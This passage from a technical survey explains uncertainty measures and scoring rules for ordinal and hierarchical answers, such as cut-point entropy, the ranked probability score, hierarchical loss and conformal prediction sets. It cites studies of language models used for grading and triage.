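A further problem, raised by Hoche and colleagues, is that entailment tests separate answers that state the same fact but differ in length. Finding roots solves this when a long answer contains a short one, because the long answer entails the short one and becomes the root. It doesn't help when two long answers add different details. "It opened in 1926, after three years of work" and "It opened in 1926, at a cost of two million dollars" agree on the year, but neither entails the other. They are separate roots, and an even split between them scores 0.693. If the added details conflict, such as two different costs, the score is 1.386, the same as for a model that splits evenly between 1926 and 1931. The method selects the most specific answers, which often contain the most irrelevant detail.

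An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking for short answers or by extracting the date before comparing answers. Dong and colleagues tested only short answers and note that longer texts would first have to be split into claims and matched across samples. For dates, a parser can identify entailments and contradictions without an NLI model. That removes most labelling errors, but set C would still score 0.

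## Answers on an ordered scale

An NLI model labels "1926" and "1931" a contradiction, and does the same for "1926" and "1726", so a score that relies on the label can't distinguish a small error from a large one. The size of the error matters most when a language model grades essays, triages patients or rates risk, because its answers are then levels on an ordered scale.

Suppose a model rates the severity of patients' symptoms from 0 (none) to 4 (critical), and we sample ten ratings for each patient. One patient gets five 2s and five 3s, and another gets five 0s and five 4s. Both sets of ratings have an entropy of 0.693, although the second is split between no symptoms and critical ones. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean rating, is 0.25 for the first patient and 4 for the second.

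### A scale as a chain of nested questions

The exact ratings "2" and "3" exclude each other, but "at least 3" entails "at least 2", which entails "at least 1". A five-level scale is therefore four nested yes-or-no questions whose answers together determine the rating.

The probability rule for years and decades applies here too, so "at least 3" can never be more probable than "at least 2". Shares of sampled ratings always satisfy this rule because every rating of 3 or more also counts towards "at least 2", but probabilities from separate questions may violate it. Edlinger, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) point out in *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* that a statistical model with separate coefficients for each question can give a higher risk for "at least 3" than for "at least 2".

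Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, use this chain to measure uncertainty. They cut the scale between each pair of neighbouring levels, measure the uncertainty about which side of the cut the answer falls on, and add up the results. If Pₖ is the share of ratings that are at least k, the score for a scale from 0 to 4 is

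U = h(P₁) + h(P₂) + h(P₃) + h(P₄)

Here h(p) is either the entropy of a yes-or-no question, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), or its variance, p(1 − p). For the patient rated 2 or 3, only "at least 3" is in doubt, and its even split gives 1 bit of entropy. For the patient rated 0 or 4, all four questions are evenly split, which gives 4 bits.

| Ten ratings | Entropy | Variance | Cut points, entropy (bits) | Cut points, variance |
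|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 "2", 5 "3" | 0.693 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 "1", 5 "3" | 0.693 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 "0", 5 "4" | 0.693 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 of each level | 1.609 | 2 | 3.39 | 0.8 |

Ordinary entropy is highest when the ratings are spread evenly over all five levels, while the other three measures are highest when the ratings are split evenly between the two ends. When ratings are split evenly between any two levels, doubling the distance between those levels doubles both cut-point scores but quadruples the variance.

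Yes-or-no questions don't capture the distance between levels if each one asks about one exact level, such as "Is it exactly 2?" An even split between two levels then gives 2 bits, however far apart they are.

### Separating noise from lack of knowledge

A forecast can be split because the outcome is unpredictable (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has not learned enough to predict it (epistemic uncertainty). Haas and Hüllermeier separate the two by training several models on different random parts of the data. At each cut, the total uncertainty is the uncertainty of the models' average forecast. The aleatoric part is the average of the models' individual uncertainties, and the epistemic part is the remainder.

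If two models each give levels 2 and 3 equal probability, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is noise. If one model is certain of 2 and the other of 3, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is lack of knowledge. If one is certain of 0 and the other of 4, the lack of knowledge is 4 bits. Ten samples from a single language model provide only one distribution, so the uncertainty can't be split this way.

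Haas and Hüllermeier ran experiments on 23 datasets of tabular records with 3 to 10 ordered levels, using ensembles of ten tree-based models. They tested how well each measure identified the predictions to withhold, first counting every error equally and then weighting each error by how many levels the prediction was off. Across all types of uncertainty, the three measures that use distance were significantly better at avoiding large errors, but the measures did not differ significantly when every error counted equally. The cut-point score with variance did best when the two tests were combined.

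The CMC dataset shows the trade-off. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is random, ordinary entropy scored 0.359 for errors of any size and 0.217 for errors weighted by distance, compared with 0.303 and 0.289 for the cut-point score with variance.

The evidence is weaker for sampled answers than these results suggest. Ten samples from one model can measure only total uncertainty, and for total uncertainty the differences among the six measures were not statistically significant. Also, none of the models tested was a language model.

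### The ranked probability score

Once we know the correct level, we can score the forecast itself. The ranked probability score, which Epstein introduced in 1969, compares the forecast with the truth at every cut. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes it as the Brier score, a squared error for probabilities, applied to cumulative probabilities. For a scale from 0 to 4 it is

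RPS = [(P₁ − o₁)² + (P₂ − o₂)² + (P₃ − o₃)² + (P₄ − o₄)²] / 4

where oₖ is 1 if the true level is at least k and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

Suppose the true severity is 3. A forecast split evenly between 2 and 3 is off by 0.5 only on "at least 3", so its score is 0.25/4 = 0.0625. A forecast split evenly between 0 and 3 is off by 0.5 on three cuts ("at least 1", "at least 2" and "at least 3"), so it scores 0.1875. Both forecasts get the same ordinary Brier score and the same log loss (−ln of the probability given to the true level). *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) illustrates this weakness of the two scores with a three-level example.

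The ranked probability score is also "proper", which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. Absolute error lacks this property. If levels 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, putting all the probability on 2 minimises the expected absolute error, even though it implies complete certainty. Under the ranked probability score, the honest forecast does better, with an expected score of 0.111 against 0.167 for the falsely certain one.

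If a model's probabilities are right, its expected ranked probability score equals its cut-point variance divided by the number of cuts. Cut-point variance is therefore a form of expected loss for ordered answers, and an evaluator can check its calibration in the same way.

Proper scores can still rank imperfect forecasts differently, as *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) notes in arguing against the ranked probability score. If the true level is 3, one forecast might give 0.5 to level 3 and 0.5 to level 0, while another gives 0.4 to level 3 and 0.6 to level 2. The first does better on log loss because it gives the true level more probability. The second does better on the ranked probability score (0.09 against 0.1875, where lower is better) because its misplaced probability is closer to the truth. Ranking the second forecast higher seems reasonable for triage,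 but someone who cares only about exact hits should use log loss.

### Calibration at every cut

The usual calibration check covers only the top label, the level with the highest probability. On an ordered scale, a model can pass this check and still be wrong about severe cases. The table gives two examples of models that make the same forecast for every patient. The first uses numbers from *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026).

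| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | "At least 2" | "At least 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, forecast | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model X, observed | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Model Y, forecast | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Model Y, observed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated on their top label, and both are right about "at least 2". But X predicts three times as many level 3 cases as occur, and Y predicts a third of the number that occur.

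The remedy is to check each cumulative probability separately. Among cases where the model gives "at least 3" a probability of 0.2, about 20% should be at level 3 or above. The same should hold for every other probability and threshold. Edlinger and colleagues consider this approach more sensible for ordered outcomes than checking one level at a time, but say the choice may depend on the clinical decision.

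A model that passes the check at every cut can still be wrong about identifiable groups of cases. In another example from Resin and colleagues, two different forecasts both give "at least 3" a probability of 0.25. The true rate is 0.1 for the more common forecast and 0.7 for the other. The overall rate is therefore 0.25, so the check doesn't detect the problem. Comparing outcomes for each full forecast, as well as for each single probability, would reveal it but takes much more data.

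### Language models that grade and triage

Language models often give far too much probability to a single level. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) examines the probabilities that four open models gave to each star rating for Amazon reviews and to each of seven sentiment levels for video transcripts. The most probable level had an average probability of 0.92 to 0.96. For the main model, Qwen2.5 7B, that level was correct for only 66% to 75% of the reviews and 32% of the transcripts. The model's log loss on reviews of beauty products was 2.052, worse than the 1.609 it would have scored by giving all five ratings equal probability.

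The model also made systematic errors, as its Amazon ratings tended to be too low and its sentiment ratings too far from neutral. Lowering the model's confidence can't correct a consistent error of one level. Wang and colleagues therefore fit a correction with five parameters, including one that shifts the forecast along the scale and one that stretches or compresses it. They prove that the correction never turns a higher reading into a lower prediction.

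With 20 labelled examples, the full method, which combines this correction with standard ones, reduced log loss on beauty products to 0.596, compared with 0.766 from adjusting the confidence alone. The most flexible alternative outperformed the full method only with 500 to 2,000 labels. All four models date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the initial error may be a different size in current systems.

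A consistent bias can also push ratings towards the middle. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had language models score 597 clock drawings from a screening test for cognitive impairment on a scale of 0 to 5. GPT-5 came within one level of the human score 92% of the time, about the same as the best model trained for the task. But the language models gave too few scores of 0 and 5, the levels that matter most for screening. Including 30 scored examples in the prompt did not remove this bias in GPT-5. Errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards, which explains some of the pattern, but the best models trained for the task had the same constraint and their scores closely followed the true distribution. Like other consistent errors, this bias may not show up in repeated sampling.

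A model's rating also depends on the format of its answer. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on health questions with four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. All 12 underestimated urgency more often when they replied in ordinary conversation than when they chose a level. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rate of underestimation rose from 7% to about 25%. An uncertainty score computed from chosen levels may therefore not apply to the advice a model gives in conversation.

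Linzmayer and colleagues also compared five samples from each model with the ratings of five physicians on 217 cases where the physicians disagreed. The models' ratings were generally more concentrated than the physicians'. Part of that gap comes from selecting cases on which these five physicians disagreed, since another five would probably have disagreed less. The ranking of the models depended on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the closest to the physicians on a distance that ignores order, but the furthest from them on one that adds up the differences at each cut.

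Top-label confidence may be no lower when a model makes the most dangerous errors. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested 11 models on simulated triage conversations based on emergency department records, with five levels of urgency. A severe error meant assigning one of the two least urgent levels to a patient recorded at one of the two most urgent. Among models with enough severe errors to compare, most were about as confident or more confident in those errors than in their correct answers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their severe errors. The recorded levels are also imperfect. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of over five million emergency visits that classed 32.2% as mistriaged.

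Some of these errors may come from where a model sets the cutoffs between levels. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate the urgency of other cases. Relabelling each chatbot's ratings improved accuracy on new messages about the same patients without missing more emergencies. The test didn't include new patients, so it doesn't show whether the correction would work in practice.

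### Are the steps equal?

Variance treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, but the order of severity levels doesn't determine how far apart they are. With the usual numbers, an even split between 3 and 4 has a variance of 0.25, and an even split between 0 and 3 has a variance of 2.25. If "critical" is much worse than level 3 and we number it 10 instead of 4, the first variance rises to 12.25 and becomes the larger of the two.

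Evidence suggests that the steps of real rating scales can be irregular. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted a statistical model to language models' ratings of text for qualities such as insult and violence. Each level of a scale should require more of the quality than the level below, but on several of the scales some steps were out of order, even though the raters mostly agreed. Merging neighbouring levels can repair such a scale, but it also changes the variance.

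Haas and Hüllermeier found that variance performed surprisingly well, and they suggest that assuming equal spacing between levels may not be a serious limitation in practice. Their test can't establish this, because it measured large errors by counting levels, which also assumes equal spacing.

Cut-point measures don't assign numbers to the levels, so renumbering "critical" doesn't affect them. Each yes-or-no question needs only the order of the levels, but adding the questions' scores with equal weight makes every cut equally important. The cut-point score is therefore 1 bit for the split between 3 and 4 and 3 bits for the split between 0 and 3, however serious "critical" is. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes the ranked probability score as designed for outcomes that we can rank but whose differences we can't quantify. But *Model Criticism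 of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) argues, correctly for the total, that the score's penalty rises by the same amount with each level and so implies equal steps.

Alternatively, we can state how serious each confusion is. If confusing levels 3 and 4 is seven times as serious as confusing any other neighbouring pair, we can give the last cut a weight of 7, and the two splits then score 7 and 3. Weighted kappa, an agreement statistic for ratings, requires a similar choice of weights.

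Weights on the cuts still treat overrating and underrating alike. When underrating is worse, the loss function can penalise it more. Suppose each level of underrating adds a loss of 5 and each level of overrating adds a loss of 1. For the patient rated 2 or 3, the best choice is 3, with an expected loss of 0.5. For the patient rated 0 or 4, it is 4, with an expected loss of 2. These penalties are a judgement about consequences, so the people responsible for the decision should set them before anyone sees the scores.

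## Answers in a category tree

Severity levels form a single sequence, but many categories form a tree. A husky is a sled dog, which is a canine, which is an animal, while a cat shares only the name "animal" with the husky. Each name entails the names above it, so names on one path up the tree are nested, and names on separate branches exclude each other.

Most research on such trees uses classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels instead of writing text. A classifier typically gives a probability to every leaf, a category with nothing below it. Suppose it gives these probabilities for two photos:

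| | Husky | Malamute | Wolf | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Photo 2 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The two photos have the same four probabilities in a different order, so both have an entropy of 1.106. "Husky" is also the top label for both. They differ when we add the probabilities up the tree. For Photo 1, sled dog gets 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85, and canine gets 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.95. For Photo 2, the sums are only 0.55 and 0.60. Someone who only needs to know whether the animal is a canine has a fairly safe answer for Photo 1, but not for Photo 2.

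By the grouping rule, the choice between canine and cat contributes 0.199 to Photo 1's entropy and 0.673 to Photo 2's. The sums correspond to support, which equals plausibility here because the classifier gives no vague answers.

### Measuring how bad a mistake is

*Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) measures the severity of a mistake by the height of the lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that contains both the predicted label and the true one. A category's height is measured from its furthest leaf. Calling a malamute a husky has a severity of 1, because both are sled dogs. The severity is 2 for calling a wolf a husky and 3 for calling a cat a husky. The expected severity of answering "husky" is 0.75 for Photo 1 and 1.40 for Photo 2.

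They applied this measure to well-known image classifiers on ImageNet, a photo collection whose labels come from a database of word meanings. Newer classifiers made far fewer mistakes than older ones, but the mix of mild and severe mistakes hardly changed. The organisers of the ImageNet competition had stopped using a hierarchical score because it ranked the entries in the same order as ordinary error rates. That is a fair reason to drop the score from a contest, but that reason doesn't apply to someone for whom one kind of mistake is much more harmful than another.

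The average severity of a classifier's mistakes can fall even as the classifier gets worse. Suppose a classifier makes 10 mistakes in 100 photos, each with a severity of 3. If it made 10 more mistakes on the same 100 photos, each with a severity of 1, the average would fall from 3 to 2, although the classifier would be wrong twice as often.

This measure compares leaves, so it works badly if the classifier can also give broad answers. The lowest common ancestor of "animal" and "husky" is "animal", with a height of 3, so the true answer "animal" would score as badly as the false answer "cat".

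Tree distance, the number of steps along the branches from the answer to the truth, handles broad answers better. If the photo shows a husky, "sled dog" is 1 step away, "malamute" 2, "animal" 3 and "cat" 4. Moving an answer down one level to a more specific category brings it one step closer if the truth lies in that category and takes it one step further away otherwise. The move therefore reduces the expected distance only when the category's probability is above 0.5, so the best answer is the deepest category above that threshold. For both photos, this is "sled dog".

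A weak classifier can lower its average tree distance by always naming the broadest class. If the four animals are equally common, guessing among them at random gives an average distance of 2.375, while always answering "animal" gives 2.25. One variant adds a penalty of c for each level of depth in the answer, which raises the required probability from 0.5 to (1 + c)/2. With c = 0.5, the required probability is 0.75, so the best answer remains "sled dog" for Photo 1 but becomes "animal" for Photo 2.

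### Training a classifier to make milder mistakes

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, also called log loss. If both photos show a husky, each has a loss of −ln 0.45 = 0.799, because the loss doesn't depend on how the classifier spreads the remaining probability. Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two changes.

Hierarchical cross-entropy splits the loss by level. The probability of husky is the probability of canine, times the probability of sled dog given canine, times the probability of husky given sled dog. The loss is then

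loss = −(λ₁ ln P(canine) + λ₂ ln P(sled dog | canine) + λ₃ ln P(husky | sled dog))

The weight at depth h is λₕ = exp(−αh), so a larger α makes errors at fine levels count less. With α = 0.5, the loss is 0.214 for Photo 1 and 0.387 for Photo 2. Most of the loss for Photo 2 comes from doubt about whether the animal is a canine. If α is very large, training does almost nothing to teach the classifier the breeds.

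Soft labels change the target instead. Each leaf's target is proportional to exp(−βd), where d is the height of its lowest common ancestor with the true label, divided by the height of the tree. With β = 3, the target for a photo of a husky is 0.64 husky, 0.24 malamute, 0.09 wolf and 0.03 cat. The loss is 1.03 for Photo 1 and 1.35 for Photo 2. A classifier that matches these targets perfectly reports 0.64 for husky even when the photo is unambiguous, so its probabilities no longer show how often it is right.

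Both methods make mistakes milder but lose some exact accuracy, by an amount that depends on α or β. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) reports that applying ordinary cross-entropy at every level also lowers accuracy at the finest level. Its method instead trains the finest level on the true labels and penalises coarser predictions that are inconsistent with the finest-level ones.

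### Choosing the best answer after training

The same probabilities can justify different answers, depending on how answers are scored. In *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) apply expected loss to trees. They leave the classifier unchanged and work out which answer has the best expected score. Besides tree distance, they study hierarchical precision and recall.

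Precision and recall are calculated from two lists, one with the answer and all its ancestors and the other with the truth and all its ancestors. Precision is the share of the answer's list that also appears in the truth's list, and recall is the share of the truth's list that also appears in the answer's. If a photo shows a husky, the truth's list is husky, sled dog, canine and animal. The answer "canine" gives the list canine and animal, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5.

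Always answering "animal" gives perfect precision, because "animal" is on every list. Naming every leaf gives perfect recall. The F-score combines the two to make both tricks costly:

F = (1 + β²) / (β²/recall + 1/precision)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall than to precision, and a β below 1 does the reverse. (This β is unrelated to the one for soft labels.) With β = 1, the true answer "canine" scores 0.667 for a husky, while the false answer "malamute" scores 0.75, because three of its four names are right. With β = 0.5, "canine" scores 0.833 and "malamute" still scores 0.75. An evaluator who considers a true but vague answer better than a false but close one should therefore avoid the usual β = 1, at least for a tree like this one.

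An answer may also combine several categories. These are the best answers for the two photos:

| Measure | Photo 1 | Photo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | husky | husky |
| Tree distance | sled dog | sled dog |
| Tree distance, c = 0.5 | sled dog | animal |
| F-score, β = 0.5 | sled dog | animal |
| F-score, β = 1 | husky | husky or cat |
| F-score, β = 2 | husky or malamute | husky or cat |

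Checking every combination of categories is impractical for a large tree because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Plaud and colleagues prove that a category can't be part of the answer with the best F-score if its probability is too low, and they use this to find that answer quickly. When the answer must be a single category, similar limits made the search about 60 times faster than trying every category.

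The rules were tested on two image collections with 608 and 1,010 leaf categories. The optimal rule for a measure almost always did better on that measure than simpler rules did, but for most measures it beat their average by only 1% to 5%. Its gain over the best simpler rule must be smaller. When a classifier is nearly certain, every sensible rule gives the same answer.

The gain grew as the images became blurrier. For one photo of a golden retriever, the rule for the F-score with β = 1 switched to "hunting dog", which is still true, while the rule that takes the most probable leaf gave a wrong answer at the two highest levels of blur. The proofs assume that the probabilities are correct, so if a classifier is overconfident about breeds, even an optimal rule will give answers that are too specific.

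### Climbing until the answer is safe enough

A system can also set a minimum probability and give the most specific answer that reaches it, instead of optimising a score. The method in *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) starts at the most probable leaf and climbs towards the root until the summed probability reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it answers "sled dog" (0.85) for Photo 1. For Photo 2, it climbs past "sled dog" (0.55) and "canine" (0.60) to "animal", which is uninformative. An ordinary selective classifier with the same threshold would decline to answer for both photos.

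Raising the threshold when climbing can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, because every ancestor of a true answer is also true. This isn't guaranteed for a rule that picks the most specific category above the threshold anywhere in the tree. Suppose a photo shows a cat, and the probabilities are 0.40 for cat, 0.30 for husky, 0.20 for malamute and 0.10 for wolf. With a threshold of 0.35, this rule gives "cat". With a threshold of 0.55, it gives "canine", which is wrong, while climbing gives "animal".

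Always answering with the root would make every answer true. Goren and colleagues therefore plot the risk, the share of answers that are false, against the information that the answers keep. For a category that covers m of the tree's M leaves, this is

information kept = 1 − ln m / ln M

A leaf keeps 1 and the root keeps 0. In the animal tree, "sled dog" keeps 0.5 and "canine" keeps 0.21. These values depend on how finely the tree divides its other branches. If the tree listed 50 breeds of cat instead of one category, "canine" would keep 0.72, although the user would learn no more about the dogs and wolves from that answer. Comparing classifiers on the same tree is therefore more meaningful than comparing values across trees.

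Across 1,115 ImageNet classifiers, climbing the tree to a broader category reduced the area under the curve of risk against information kept by 14.9% on average, compared with declining to answer. The rule that searches the whole tree reduced it by 6.9%. In one example, a classifier that always named a leaf was wrong 13% of the time. With a threshold of 0.77, its error rate fell to 4% and its answers kept 80% of the information.

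The method first calibrates the leaf probabilities, because each sum combines many of them and small errors can add up. Goren and colleagues also cite a claim that classifiers trained with either of Bertinetto and colleagues' two methods are poorly calibrated, which would make those classifiers a poor starting point for climbing the tree.

Goren and colleagues use labelled photos not used in training to find the threshold that will give, say, 95% true answers, because even calibrated probabilities don't show this directly. For each photo, they record the lowest threshold at which the climb gives a true answer. If Photo 1 shows a wolf, for example, the threshold has to be above 0.85. They then choose a threshold high enough for about 95% of these photos. With 5,000 photos and a target of 99%, the accuracy on new photos differed from the target by 0.02 percentage points on average, compared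 with 0.63 for a 2012 method. The answers also kept more information, 0.40 against 0.22.

### Answer sets with a guaranteed success rate

Choosing a threshold on held-out data is the central idea of conformal prediction, which usually returns a set of labels instead of one. It works with any classifier that produces scores. Suppose we want the sets to contain the true label 90% of the time:

1. Take 1,000 labelled photos that the classifier didn't see in training.
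2. For each photo, subtract the probability of its true label from 1. A high result means that the truth surprised the classifier.
3. Sort the results and take the 901st smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new photo, include every label whose result is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.70, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30. That gives "husky, malamute" for Photo 1 and "husky, cat" for Photo 2.

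If the new photo comes from the same source as the other 1,000, its result is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 1,001. It is therefore among the lowest 901 at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a bad classifier produces larger sets.

The guarantee applies to the average over photos, not to each photo. If 10% of the photos show wolves, the sets could contain the correct answer for only half of the wolf photos and 94.4% of the others, and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also doesn't mean that Photo 2 has a 90% chance of showing a husky or a cat; the classifier assigns that a probability of 85%.

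The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a system with an unlucky set may miss the truth more often than promised for as long as it uses that threshold. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, add a safety margin. Under their simplest formula, to be 90% confident that the sets miss the truth at most 10% of the time, someone with 1,000 calibration photos must choose sets that miss on fewer than 6.6% of those photos. They recommend tighter formulas in practice. The method also works for other losses, including ones based on a hierarchy, as long as the loss never rises when the set grows.

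Both guarantees can fail if new cases differ from the calibration data. Corbetta, Finos and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints*, consider laboratories that use labelled cells from earlier experiments to identify cells from new patients, whose mix of cell types may differ. They resample the calibration cells to match the mix that the classifier estimates for the new ones. This correction assumes that laboratories have already removed other differences between the experiments. It also assumes that the classifier's probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows, so the guarantees no longer hold for every classifier.

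### Making the sets fit the tree

An ordinary conformal set can contain labels scattered across the tree, which makes it hard to read. A single category is easier to understand but can include far too many labels. For Photo 2, the only category that contains both husky and cat is "animal".

Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, test a compromise that allows a small number of categories. Their method for a single category climbs from the most probable leaf, with a threshold from held-out data. A second method allows up to three categories from different branches. The table shows the average number of leaf labels in an answer when the target is 90%, which all three methods met almost exactly:

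| Dataset | One category | Up to three | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of photos) | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Caltech-256 (256 classes of objects) | 44.7 | 20.3 | 3.6 |
| PlantCLEF 2015 (1,000 plant species) | 520.9 | 389.7 | 44.1 |

For the plants, single-category answers covered more than half of all species on average. The classifier's top answer was right for only 42% of these photos. The tree also has only three levels (family, genus and species), so when the classifier confuses two families, the only category that contains both is the root. In one example, the single-category answer contained all 1,000 species, while the three-category answer contained three similar-looking species, including the right one. But sets with no limit on the number of categories took about 40 categories to describe on average, so their small size doesn't make them easy to use.

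These methods also involve chance. Each step up the tree can add a lot of probability, so always stopping at the first category past the threshold makes the sets larger than necessary. On CIFAR-10, the single-category method without randomisation always returned all ten classes. Mortier and colleagues therefore use a random draw to decide when to return the category one step lower. This brings average coverage close to 90%, but two identical photos can receive different answers, which would be hard to explain to a patient.

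In *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025) let the number of categories in an answer vary from case to case. They give each answer a penalty equal to the number of categories in it plus β times the number of leaves it covers. The method considers different ways to divide all the leaves into non-overlapping categories, such as "sled dog, wolf, cat" or "canine, cat". For each division, it keeps the categories that pass the threshold. It then returns the result with the lowest penalty.

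With the earlier cutoff of 0.30, the answer for Photo 1 is "sled dog", which replaces "husky, malamute" without adding any leaves. For Photo 2, "husky, cat" has a penalty of 2 + 2β and "animal" has a penalty of 1 + 4β. The method returns "animal" if β is below 0.5 and "husky, cat" if it is above. A user who dislikes long lists more than vague answers would choose a low β.

Picking whichever of several sets has the lowest penalty can break the guarantee, because each set may miss the true answer in different cases. Choosing a threshold at which all the sets contain the true answer at once, at the desired rate, restores the guarantee. A category is never less probable than a leaf inside it, so the threshold for leaves is strict enough for all the sets. On ImageNet, with a target of 98%, the chosen set contained the true answer 98.8% of the time with this correction and 93.2% of the time with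 a separate threshold for each division.

On ImageNet, the corrected method's answers contained 3.7 categories on average, compared with 11.0 labels in an ordinary conformal set, but they covered 86 leaves instead of 11. Whether that is an improvement depends on the user. The authors compared 500 pairs of answers themselves and preferred the corrected method's answers for 71% of the ImageNet photos. They could tell which method had produced which answer, so this is weak evidence about other people's preferences.

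Some hierarchies are not trees, because a category can have several parents. In an example from Corbetta and colleagues, an enterocyte, a cell of the intestinal lining, is both a columnar epithelial cell and an intestinal epithelial cell. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.63 changes the answer from one parent to the other, and the new category may leave out cell types that the old one contained, including the true one. To prevent this, they also keep the leaves of every ancestor whose probability is below the threshold, which in this example expands the answer to all epithelial cells.

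### When separate levels contradict each other

Many systems need an answer at each level of the tree. One way is to calibrate each level separately, but the resulting sets may contradict each other, even if all the probabilities come from the same classifier. Suppose the classifier is usually so confident about canine versus cat that calibration sets the cutoff for that level at 0.97, while the cutoff for leaves is 0.30. For Photo 1, the leaf set contains husky and malamute, but the set at the level above is empty because canine has a probability of only 0.95.

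*Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* (Pérez-Jove, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when a network monitor tries to identify a device's operating system from its traffic. The data had 12 families, such as Windows and Android, 50 major versions and 88 minor versions. The paper compared level-by-level calibration, which uses a separate classifier for each level, to a projected method, which calibrates only the finest level and then adds the parents of every version in the prediction set.

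| Target | Method | Families: truth included | Families: average set size | Cases with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Level by level | 98.0% | 1.11 | 39.5% |
| 98% | Projected | 99.2% | 1.38 | 0% |
| 95% | Level by level | 95.0% | 0.99 | 30.4% |
| 95% | Projected | 98.0% | 1.20 | 0% |
| 90% | Level by level | 90.0% | 0.92 | 23.7% |
| 90% | Projected | 96.3% | 1.06 | 0% |

A set is contradictory if it contains a version without its parent, or a parent without any of its versions. In an extreme case, the family set contains Windows while the version set contains Android 11. Some contradictions arise because one level returns an empty set and another does not. Empty sets are also why the average size can be below 1.

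The projected sets are larger because a single plausible version keeps its whole family in the set. But comparing the methods at the same target exaggerates the difference in size, since the projected sets contain the true family more often than required. When both methods include the true family 98.0% of the time, the projected sets have an average size of 1.20, compared with 1.11 for the other method, a difference of about 8%.

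The projected method also gives a stronger guarantee, which covers all three levels together. If its finest set contains the truth, all the sets above it do too. With a 90% target, all three levels are therefore right together at least 90% of the time. If three levels are each right 90% of the time but their errors never coincide, all three are right in only 70% of cases.

Pérez-Jove and colleagues recommend the projected method for automatic access rules, because a rule such as "block every Android version before 11" can't be applied to a set that combines Windows with Android 11. They suggest separate levels for analysts who mainly need the family and can resolve contradictions themselves. An analyst who needs only the family could ignore the version sets and so never see a contradiction.

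## Choosing how specific a language model's answer should be

Moving up to a broader category requires a tree that lists the categories. Free text has no such tree, so a system that replaces an uncertain answer with a broader one has to write the broader answer itself, and it needs evidence that this answer is true.

Repeated samples can supply that evidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. The sampled answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so all three dates are wrong but have the right year. Showing any one of them would be an error, but declining to answer would withhold the correct year.

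### Returning what the samples share

Yona and colleagues propose Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG). It samples several answers and then prompts a language model to combine them into one coarser answer, or to reply "IDK" (I don't know) if they have nothing meaningful in common. For Bils, the result should be "1958".

They describe the combined answer both as the most specific answer consistent with the samples and as what the samples have in common. For set B (four "the 1920s", three "1926", three "1929"), both descriptions give "the 1920s". The descriptions differ for set C (nine "the 1920s", one "1926"). "1926" is consistent with all ten samples, so its plausibility is 1, but all ten have only the decade in common. The second description is safer because it requires every sample to support the answer.

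Under either description, one stray sample can make the answer much less specific. If nine answers are "1926" and one is "1931", no single year or decade fits them all. Drawing more samples makes a stray more likely, so it tends to make the answer coarser.

To test the method, Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA-EQ, a dataset of 12,452 questions, each with a list of correct answers from most to least specific. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. A language model wrote the less specific answers using descriptions from Wikidata. In a manual check of 124 questions, every answer was correct, though a few were trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer.

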